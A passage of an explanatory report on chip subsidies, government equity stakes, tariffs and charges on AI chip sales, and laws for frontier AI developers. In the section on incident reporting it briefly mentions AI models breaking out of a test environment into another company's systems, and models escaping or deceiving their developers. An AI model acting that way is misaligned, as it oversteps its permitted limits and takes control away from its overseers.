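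A final award entitles the company to payment only as it completes milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or reaching a minimum level of production. These contracts set three kinds of date, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. A company that misses a milestone's anticipated date can still collect the money, but if it misses the later due date, it loses that payment. If the company has not finished the whole project by the clawback date, Commerce may reclaim earlier payments.

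Many contracts also require companies to share any profits above an agreed level with the government. GAO found in December 2025 that Commerce had negotiated such terms for 27 of the first 40 projects. Commerce wanted to discourage applicants from understating their likely profits to get bigger grants, and did not expect to earn much from the terms.

A company that takes an award also has to limit its expansion in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea for ten years. It may increase capacity there by at most 5% at an advanced factory and 10% at an existing factory for older chips. It may build a new factory for older chips only if at least 85% of the output goes into products used in that country. Commerce can recover the whole award if the company breaks these rules. The tax credit has a similar ten-year condition. The limits matter most to Samsung and SK hynix, which took American grants and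 own large memory factories in China.

By July 2026 Commerce had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in grants for 49 projects. GAO counted only $13.1 billion paid by April 2026, or 42% of the grants awarded by then. Intel had received $7.865 billion of this, its entire award. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22% of their awards.

Slow payment is partly a sign that the conditions work, since companies receive the money after they build. The companies other than Intel had completed 24 milestones, all by their due dates and about half by the anticipated dates. Another 125 were still in progress, nine of them behind schedule.

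The Commerce Department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion in research money. Most of the cancelled money was for a national research centre that the department decided its previous leaders had set up illegally. The department had spent only $507 million on the research programmes, and GAO found that it had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements.

### Intel's grants become shares

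In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid subsidies into a shareholding. Intel was still due $5.7 billion of its factory grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces. In return for this $8.9 billion, Intel issued the government 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The market price that day was $24.80.

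The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to deter the company from selling that business.

The government gave up most of its control over what Intel builds in the deal. The Commerce Department removed the milestones that Intel had not yet reached and agreed to treat the projects as complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already spent that much, so all six of its projects immediately counted as complete, including the Ohio factory, which is not due to open until 2030.

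Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the government's stake in Intel at about $61 billion at the company's record share price in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November. The lower figure is still 2.7 times the $8.9 billion invested, but the gain is unrealized, and selling the shares would weaken the government's protection against a break-up of the company.

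An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, has sued the company's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that court documents from the case suggest Commerce left Intel little choice. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026. Intel had warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might undo the deal.

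### Later shareholdings

Since then, Commerce has often asked for shares when it makes an award. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet factories, gave the government shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same size, and warrants (rights to buy more shares) worth about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. The magnet maker Vulcan Elements and affiliates of Crucible Metals also gave the government equity. Commerce made these awards more in response to China's control of minerals than to any shortage of chip factories.

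Commerce is also using the research money to acquire equity. It awarded $150 million to xLight, which wants to use particle accelerators as a light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography; $500 million to SandboxAQ for AI-designed materials; and $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that survive harsh environments. All three companies will give the government equity, as will nine quantum-computing companies with preliminary awards totalling about $2 billion.

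The US government does not take shares in every chipmaker it subsidizes. GAO does not mention any government stake in Bosch, which received $225 million for a factory in California, and GlobalFoundries has said that the government took no stake in it. A company therefore can't tell from the published rules whether it will have to give up shares in return for a grant.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona project has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. On 4 December 2026 President Trump attended the ground-breaking for a fifth factory and put the total at $365 billion. TSMC said the total was still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab* (2026). The White House repeated the higher figure in a release the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona*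 (2026).

Far less of the project is producing chips. The table combines dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) with the equipment schedule from Chen's July article, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

| Factory | State of the work | Production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Running and contributing to profits | 4-nanometre-class chips in volume since late 2024 |
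| Second | Building finished in 2025; equipment due from late 2026 | 3-nanometre chips planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due from September 2027 | 2-nanometre-class chips planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | No date in either report |
| Fifth | Ground broken in December 2026 | No public date |

Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the first Phoenix factory in 2026. That is production at scale, but an iPhone contains several chips, and Phoenix's share of Apple's supply can't be calculated from that number. AI processors also need to be packaged with their memory. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and another company, Amkor, plans to open one nearby in 2028. Until such plants open, AI processors made in Phoenix are packaged mainly in Taiwan, so the project does not yet protect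 American buyers from a blockade of Taiwan.

It is unclear how much of the expansion subsidies caused. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant was about 10% of the $65 billion it planned to spend at the time of the award, but is 2.5% of the $265 billion it now plans to spend. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the threat of tariffs for the 2025 increase, CBS News reported at the time. NIST, the Commerce agency that manages the grants, credited a trade deal with Taiwan for the 2026 increase. According to Fortune (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the company was responding to "strong multiyear demand" from American customers.

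All three may be partly right, but demand probably matters most to the timing. TSMC pushed back its second factory in early 2024, partly because of uncertainty about its grant, and later brought it forward because of orders for AI chips. The tax credit also matters, since 35% of a $20 billion factory is $7 billion, more than TSMC's entire grant. TSMC broke ground on the fifth factory less than four weeks before the deadline for starting construction. Evidence from other companies also suggests that subsidies influence plans. A National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that American chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate first passed a bill that included the funding.

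### Programmes elsewhere

The other large programmes differ in how they pay as well as how much, so their headline totals are not directly comparable. Some totals include private money, loans, or shares that the government may later sell.

| Programme | Announced size | Main form | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act (2023) | €43 billion, public and private | National grants that the Commission approves | Several factories for car and industrial chips; Intel cancelled the largest project |
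| Japan, Rapidus | About ¥2.9 trillion planned to March 2028 | Research funding, shares and loan guarantees | Working 2-nanometre transistors in 2025; mass production planned for 2027 |
| South Korea | ₩33 trillion package (2025) | Tax credits, loans and infrastructure | Samsung and SK hynix lead the market for high-bandwidth memory |
| India (2021) | ₹760 billion for chips and displays | Half of a project's cost, plus help from states | Packaging plants opening; first large factory under construction |
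| China, "Big Fund" (2014, 2019 and 2024) | About ¥687 billion | State funds that buy shares | Large domestic chipmakers, but no rival to TSMC at the leading edge |

The EU wanted a fifth of world chip production by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors called this very unlikely, citing a Commission forecast of 11.7%. Only €3.3 billion of the Chips Act's €43 billion comes from the EU budget, and most of the rest depends on national governments and companies. Germany had promised Intel €9.9 billion for factories in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in July 2025. A TSMC joint venture in Dresden, with €5 billion of German aid, is going ahead, but it will make older types of chip for cars and industry, not AI processors. In September 2025 all 27 member states called for the act to be revised. The planned revision, usually called Chips Act 2.0, is meant to speed up approvals and increase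 support for chip design.

For AI, the EU has emphasised buying computing power more than making processors. It plans "gigafactories", which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In 2025 the Commission proposed up to five. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua, or a little over €4 billion each. Private investors are expected to pay most of this. The centres would give European laboratories somewhere to train large models, but much of the money would go to Nvidia and the other foreign companies that supply the chips.

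Japan is backing two very different chipmaking projects. It subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto that makes older types of chips for cars and cameras. The factory opened on schedule in 2024, and a more advanced one is under construction beside it. The other project is Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 that is trying to go straight to 2-nanometre chips with technology licensed from IBM, although no Japanese company had made advanced processors for over a decade. Rapidus has made a working transistor, but it still has to raise its yield (the share of chips that work) and win customers from TSMC. The state bears most of the risk and has bought shares in Rapidus, including a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions.

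South Korea has less need to find a national champion because Samsung and SK hynix already earn large profits. It gives large companies a tax credit of 20% on chip investment and smaller ones 30%. India, by contrast, is still trying to enter the industry. Micron opened a memory-packaging plant in Gujarat in early 2026, and the Tata group is building a factory there with technology from Taiwan's Powerchip, for chips at 28 nanometres and above. The central government pays half the cost of each project, a much larger share than the United States pays.

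China's national funds have invested in SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and many equipment companies. The third fund, set up in 2024, is the largest at ¥344 billion (about $47 billion). Some of the investments went badly. Tsinghua Unigroup, a heavily indebted state-backed chip group, entered bankruptcy restructuring in 2021, and investigators opened a corruption case against the head of the first fund in 2022. But the surviving companies now supply much of what Chinese factories need, and a government that expects foreign suppliers to cut it off may find the losses acceptable.

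### Should the state be a shareholder?

Supporters of state shareholdings argue that taxpayers who share a company's risk should also share its profits. A grant gives the public no share of the profits if the company thrives, while the government's Intel shares have gained billions in value. A long-term owner can also protect a business that ordinary shareholders might sell for a quick profit. The government's right to buy more Intel shares is meant to provide this protection.

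TSMC is the best example in favour of state shareholdings. Taiwan's government put up almost half of its starting capital in 1987, when private investors were reluctant, and still owns about 6%. But Taiwan was paying for a company that would not otherwise have existed. Washington gave Intel money it had already promised in exchange for shares, and dropped the milestones Intel had to meet to receive it. If the aim was to increase American chipmaking, Washington would have done better to keep the milestones when it took the shares.

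Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service warn of "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism". The risk is greatest when the owner is also the regulator. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, gives grants to Intel's competitors and, through BIS, decides which AI chips Nvidia and AMD may sell to China. No one has shown that it has favoured Intel in these decisions, but a competitor that receives an unfavourable decision now has a reason to suspect it. Foreign governments may also treat a part-owned company as an arm of the American state, which is a risk for Intel because it earns most of its revenue abroad.

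Profit-sharing clauses could give taxpayers some of the gains without making the government an owner, so it would have no vote and no shares whose price it might want to protect. The Commerce Department included these clauses in many CHIPS contracts but has since removed them from two projects and revised them for a third.

### Limits on private capital

Governments also restrict where private investors may put their money. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred American investors from funding some Chinese technology companies and required them to report other investments. The government is concerned more about the management advice, contacts and credibility that come with a well-known American investor than about the money, which China has in abundance.

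For chips, the rules ban investment in Chinese companies that make advanced processors or memory, design restricted AI chips, or develop chip-design software or certain manufacturing equipment. Investors must report stakes in companies that make or design less advanced chips. For AI, the rules depend on a model's purpose and training compute.

| AI system that the Chinese company develops | American investor's position |
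|---|---|
| Made for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned, whatever the compute |
| More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>24</sup> if trained mainly on biological sequences | Banned |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP but under the limits above | Must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or less, with no sensitive use | No duty |

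DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so that model alone would not have barred an American fund from investing in DeepSeek, as long as the fund notified the Treasury. In fact, a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's work, so there was no American investment for the rules to block. The rules also exempt shares traded on a stock exchange, so American funds can still buy shares in Alibaba, which trains its own large models.

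Another gap involves companies that build products on other people's models. In 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark invested in Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders. Benchmark's lawyers reportedly concluded that the rules didn't apply because Manus had not trained its own model. The Treasury asked about the deal anyway. In December 2025 Congress wrote the restrictions into law and gave the Treasury until March 2027 to issue new regulations, which will also cover more technologies and countries. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

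Governments also screen foreign takeovers of domestic companies. In the United States, CFIUS, a committee of officials led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies and of some minority stakes in sensitive ones. It can demand changes, such as keeping foreign owners away from certain technology, or advise the president to block the deal. In 2017 President Trump stopped a Chinese-backed fund from buying Lattice, which makes programmable chips.

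European governments have become stricter too. In 2022 Britain ordered Nexperia, the Chinese-owned company later involved in the Dutch dispute, to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Wales that it had bought the year before. Screening a sale beforehand is easier than undoing it after it has gone through. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to require every member state to screen foreign investments in sensitive areas, including chips and AI.

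China can also block deals between foreign companies, because its merger rules cover any large deal whose parties have enough sales in China. Intel agreed in 2022 to buy Tower, an Israeli foundry, for $5.4 billion, partly to gain experience making chips for other companies. Chinese regulators had not approved the purchase by the August 2023 deadline, so Intel abandoned it and paid Tower a $353 million termination fee.

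## Tariffs and charges on chip sales

Governments can also favour domestic chipmaking by taxing imports. The United States has threatened broad chip tariffs since 2025, but the tariff it imposed in January 2026 covers very few products and exempts most American buyers. It applies mainly to chips that pass through the country on their way to China. Critics therefore see it as a tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

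### From investigation to proclamation

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Secretary first investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, and has 270 days to report. If the Secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and what to do. The president can then impose tariffs or quotas, or negotiate with exporting countries. If negotiations produce no agreement within 180 days, the president can take other measures.

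Section 232 counts the nation's economic welfare as part of its security, so the government can easily find that imports threaten national security, and courts have rarely overturned such a finding. The law became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of President Trump's other tariffs did not authorise tariffs.

The Commerce Department opened its chip investigation in April 2025, and Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Trump the report on 22 December. Lutnick found that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs. He recommended an immediate 25% tariff on a narrow group of chips during trade talks, and broader tariffs afterwards, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Trump adopted the plan on 14 January in the proclamation *Adjusting Imports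 of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026).

### A tariff that fits two chips

The tariff applies to computers and computer parts whose processors fall within one of two narrow bands.

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Nvidia H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | AMD MI325X (about 20,900 and 6,000) |

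The tariff does not cover the H100, whose memory is too slow, or Nvidia's newer B200, which is too fast. The H200 and MI325X are also the two chips BIS named that week when it eased its policy on sales to China.

Seven exceptions cover chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civilian industry and the public sector. To qualify, a data centre must need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A startup must be an "emerging growth company" under securities law, which broadly means its annual revenue is below $1.235 billion.

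| Import | Does the 25% tariff apply? |
|---|---|
| H200s for a new 150-megawatt AI data centre in Texas | No |
| H200s for a large company's new 60-megawatt data centre | Yes, unless another exception applies |
| B200s for either data centre | No, because the chip is outside both bands |
| H200s for testing in the United States and sale to China | Yes |

Trump's stated reason for sparing data centres was that their imports help to build up the American technology supply chain. They also have few domestic alternatives. The United States imports more than 95% of its servers, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026). (CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, is a lobby whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.)

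The tariff barely affected the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that the United States imported in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (DIGITIMES, 2026). Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption, but a bigger reason is probably that the tariff covers only narrow bands of chips. A server full of B200s would owe nothing even without the exemption. The exemption will matter much more if the government extends the tariff to other chips and to servers in general.

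### The estimated cost of taxing data centres

CCIA tried to estimate what such an extension would cost. Its June 2026 study first works out how much a 25% tariff would add to the cost of a data centre. Computing equipment makes up 78% of data-centre spending, and the study assumes that 80% of it is imported and that buyers pay the whole tariff:

0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6%

It then assumes how much planned construction companies would cancel, move abroad or delay beyond 2030.

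| Who is building | Share of planned spending | Assumed share lost | Loss as a share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies using their own money | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Developers and AI specialists that rely on debt | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Others | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The total is $450 billion, or $90 billion a year, which is 20% of the $2.25 trillion that the study expects companies to spend from 2026 to 2030. CCIA assumes that each lost dollar of investment reduces output by a dollar, then uses a standard rule relating output to unemployment to estimate that 243,000 jobs are at risk.

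The result depends heavily on the assumed losses, especially the 40% share of projects assumed to fail. CCIA defends that figure by noting that investors in such projects commonly expect annual returns of 11 to 19%, and argues that a 15.6% rise in costs would wipe out roughly all of that return. But this compares a one-off cost with a yearly return. A project that costs $100 million and earns $15 million a year indefinitely returns 15%, and would still return 13% if it cost $115.6 million. If a project had to earn all its money within five years, the same rise in costs would cut its return from 15% to about 9%. Debt would make the fall steeper. Some projects would fail, but the study gives no evidence that the share would be 40%. If the share were 20%, the estimated loss would drop from $90 billion a year to $63 billion.

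The study also leaves out the tariff's revenue. Under CCIA's assumptions, the Treasury would collect about $56 billion a year if 80% of the construction went ahead. Companies would pay this money to the government, so it would not be a loss to the country as a whole.

In October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) doubled the lobby's estimate to $180 billion a year and 474,000 jobs. The estimated cost increase was still 15.6%. The higher total came mainly from a larger forecast of data-centre spending, so the new estimate adds little evidence about how companies would respond to a tariff.

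CCIA's members would pay much of this tariff, and the lobby had opposed it before doing the study. In August 2025, CCIA and TechNet's *Letter on Semiconductor Tariffs* urged the administration to avoid "overly broad tariffs". CCIA now wants the exemption to cover data centres below 100 megawatts too. ITIF, a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund, estimates in *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* that a 25% tariff on chips would reduce American output by a cumulative $1.6 trillion over ten years. That figure covers the whole economy, so it can't confirm CCIA's estimate for data centres.

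### The second phase

Trump's proclamation required Lutnick to report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The report was still unpublished on 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026).

That day Politico reported that officials were considering duties on laptops, games consoles and data-centre servers. Commerce officials had said privately that the January exemptions might not carry over, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Lutnick reportedly favoured letting each company import some chips duty-free, with the amount based on how much production it had committed to the United States.

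On 2 September Lutnick confirmed that the government was preparing a broader tariff and that relief would depend on investment in the United States. "If you build here, you don't pay," he told CNBC, as Yonhap's *Lutnick* (2026) reported. In late October CCIA said the exemption was still under review. As of early December, neither the July report nor a proclamation of the broader tariff is known to have appeared.

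The trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026 shows how such relief could work. A Taiwanese company building an American factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a factory that can process 30,000 wafers a month could therefore import 75,000 wafers' worth a month during construction and 45,000 afterwards. With the 30,000 made at the factory, it could still supply 75,000 a month duty-free.

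If tariff relief depended on investment pledges, officials would have to decide which pledges count, and companies would have a reason to announce more than they expected to build. TSMC's total for Arizona is already in doubt. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that the company put the total at $265 billion, although its own chief executive announced the disputed extra $100 billion. SK hynix raises a different problem, because its Indiana plant will package memory chips that it makes in South Korea.

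Trump credits his tariffs for TSMC's investment, but *Trump heads to Arizona next week for a high-stakes expansion* (Boak, 2026) notes that construction began under President Biden. TSMC's American customers have so far paid little or no chip tariff, so any effect on the investment must have come mainly from the threat of a tariff.

A tariff also can't remove the practical limits on construction. TSMC's finance chief said in July that the company faced shortages of construction workers and infrastructure, according to *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026). The article appeared in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which has a reason to stress the plan's weaknesses, but TSMC should know what is slowing its own project.

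The administration is already combining import duties on polysilicon, the purified silicon used to make wafers and solar panels, with relief for companies that invest in the United States. In August, Trump announced price floors and a 15% tariff on polysilicon products (Reuters, *Trump unveils trade actions to compete with China on solar and chips*, 2026). The tariff was due to start on 4 December, with exemptions for chip-related companies that make such investments (Chuang, *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff*, 2026).

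### A share of sales to China

The government has also sought money from chip exports. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308 chips in China, in return for export licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government expected the money but had published no regulation requiring it, and warned that such a payment could expose the company to lawsuits.

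When Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, he said that 25% would go to the United States. This time the government used an import tariff, which works in three steps:

1. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan to the United States for the laboratory test that BIS requires before export to China.
2. The chips fall within the tariff's first band, and none of the exceptions for American uses applies, so Nvidia owes 25% on entry.
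3. After the test, Nvidia ships the chips to China. An importer that re-exports goods can usually reclaim 99% of the duty through a refund called drawback, but Trump's proclamation rules out drawback for this tariff.

Companies may be able to avoid the tariff by using a foreign-trade zone, an area inside the country where duty is due only if goods enter the American market. Under the proclamation, the tariff on chips in a zone is due "upon entry for consumption", so it might never apply to chips that the laboratory tested inside a zone and Nvidia then exported. BIS could make payment a condition of the licence, but the charge would then look much more like a tax on exports.

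### The ban on export taxes

Under the U.S. Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this clause strictly. In 1996, in a case brought by IBM, it struck down a tax on insurance for goods on their way abroad, although the tax was not aimed at exports. Two years later it barred the government from collecting a harbour tax on exports. The government called that tax a fee for using ports, but the Court noted that exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, which is a poor measure of how much they use a port.

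The 15% share is hard to defend under these decisions because it rises with the value of the sale and pays for no service. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids fees for processing licence applications. Defenders can answer that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay, and that a government that may refuse a licence may also charge for one. But courts have often stopped governments from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even when the government could have refused the benefit.

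The 25% tariff has a better legal basis. Congress has authorised presidents to adjust imports, and the duty is due when the chips arrive, before their export begins. The government can also argue that drawback is a statutory benefit and that nobody has a constitutional right to it.

Critics can point to what the tariff does in practice. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, describes the targeted products as "not intended for use in the United States". Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the measure under American export policy for the H200. The tariff also fits its stated purpose poorly, because a chip that stays in the country only for testing doesn't make the United States more dependent on foreign suppliers. A court would probably uphold the charge if it looked only at its form, but might not if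 it considered who pays.

Such a case may never reach a court. Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, but they want the licences and have little reason to challenge the terms. Competitors and taxpayers would struggle to show that the charge had harmed them directly.

Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised a policy objection in 2025, warning that revenue-sharing could encourage the government to approve sales that strengthen China. A charge does not make a chip less useful to China's army, but if BIS has good reasons to allow a sale anyway, the charge gives taxpayers some of the profit.

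### What the government would collect, and what it has

The two charges could raise quite different sums from a $1 billion sale. The 15% share applies to revenue, but a tariff normally applies to the price in the sale that brings goods into the country. If Nvidia paid its Asian manufacturers $400 million for chips that it resold for $1 billion, customs officers might apply the tariff to the $400 million.

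| Charge on a $1 billion sale | Amount on which the charge is calculated | Government receives |
|---|---|---|
| 15% revenue share | $1 billion | $150 million |
| 25% tariff on the full sale price | $1 billion | $250 million |
| 25% tariff on a lower import price | $400 million | $100 million |

The second charge has the higher rate but could bring in less revenue than the first. Nvidia could pass on some of the cost by raising its prices in China.

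No official total is known for either charge. Nvidia reported about $50 million of H20 sales in the three months to October 2025, on which a 15% charge would have been about $7.5 million. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, on which the same charge would have been about $58.5 million. No known public record shows that either company paid.

Deliveries give a rough estimate of the tariff on the H200. If Chinese companies received 50,000 chips at the reported price of about $27,000 each, sales came to $1.35 billion and the tariff to at most about $340 million. The tariff would be much less if customs officers used a lower import price. If all of the nearly 880,000 chips that BIS approved had been shipped at about $27,000 each, the maximum tariff would have been about $5.9 billion.

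### Tariffs on older Chinese chips

The United States uses a different law to impose tariffs on ordinary Chinese chips, such as those in cars and washing machines. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate unfair practices by a foreign country and impose tariffs in response. A Section 301 tariff has applied to Chinese semiconductors since 2018, and the Biden administration raised it from 25% to 50% in January 2025.

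Just before leaving office, the Biden administration also opened an investigation into China's support for makers of older chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration concluded that China's practices were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. It set the additional tariff at zero for 18 months, so the total rate stays at 50% until June 2027. The Trade Representative must announce the new rate at least 30 days before it takes effect. The delay avoided a new dispute soon after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, and it gives American manufacturers time to find other suppliers.

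These tariffs don't cover most Chinese chips that arrive inside finished products. An importer pays the chip tariff on a Chinese microcontroller shipped as a component, but if it arrives inside a washing machine, the importer pays the washing machine rate instead. To tax these chips, customs officers would need to know where each one came from, and many manufacturers don't know themselves.

A separate Section 301 investigation into excess manufacturing capacity abroad could also affect AI servers. In October CCIA expected a decision within weeks and asked for the data-centre exemption to apply there too. It argued that tariffs meant to counter a surplus make no sense for computing equipment, which is in short supply. It also disputed that a surge in servers from Mexico had widened the trade deficit. According to the census figures it cited, the number of processing units imported from Mexico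 fell by 9% between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times.

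## Rules for developers of the most capable AI models

Chip licences and tariffs apply to hardware, but the EU and several American states also impose legal obligations on the companies that train the most capable models. The US Congress is considering bills that would let officials block a model's release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes an emerging consensus that developers should write, publish and follow safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on whether developers should need permission.

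### From training plan to release

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to train a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and sell it in Europe and America. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would take about three months. It would pass the EU's compute threshold within three days and California's after about a month.

The EU is the first to require notice. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before the main training run, so the notice may be due before training begins. California's SB 53 requires no such notice, although it treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as the run starts. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration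 for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The company then has to assess the model's dangers. The AI Act requires it to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks and protect the weights from theft. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what results would make it act, and how it secures unreleased models. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

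California lets each company set its own limits in a framework and requires the company to follow them, so a company can comply even if its limits are lax. The EU gives more detail in a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on a model's uses and restrictions by the time they release it, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Signatories of the EU code send the Commission's AI Office a longer report that outsiders mostly don't see. Developers don't need approval from either government, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, and order the developer to withdraw it from the EU market. The EU duties began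 on 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

### Incidents, audits and fines

If a model breaks out of a test environment and enters another company's systems, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, its developer may have to report the incident to the government. California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some harms to health or property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

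The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that physically hurts nobody must be reported only if it fits another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This helps explain why California concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not have to be reported.

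Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements to the California and New York laws but adds independent audits. It is the first state law to require them annually for large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The EU code asks signatories to use independent evaluators in most cases, but does not ask them to commission a yearly audit of the whole company.

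| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Notice to officials | Within two weeks of foreseeing that a model will cross the threshold | None before training | Registration of large developers |
| Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours |
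| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No |
| Highest fine | 3% of world revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For the imagined company, the EU's maximum fine is $60 million. California's is $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of a year's revenue. The company would spend more than that on chips in a day of training, since 100,000 H100s at $2 an hour each cost $4.8 million a day. The American fines are too small to deter a company that expects to gain much from breaking the rules. Publicity and lawsuits may deter it more, and SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers.

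The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that loosened it and made it similar to California's law. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not its rules for developers of general-purpose models.

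### Registration in China

Unlike these laws, China's rules require a security assessment before release. Since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry one out and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

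Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the developer prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In a random sample, the model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Many of the questions concern politics, because the standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values".

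The Chinese rules have no compute threshold, so even a small public chatbot can need registration. A model that a company uses only internally does not, however large it is. The system works much like licensing, because a service can't legally launch until the regulator accepts the filing. It has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing new models quickly, which weakens the claim that any review before release would paralyse an AI industry. But checking a chatbot's answers is easier than finding out whether a model can run a cyberattack, so the Chinese experience is a poor guide to how long a serious safety review would take.

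### From compulsory reports to a voluntary review

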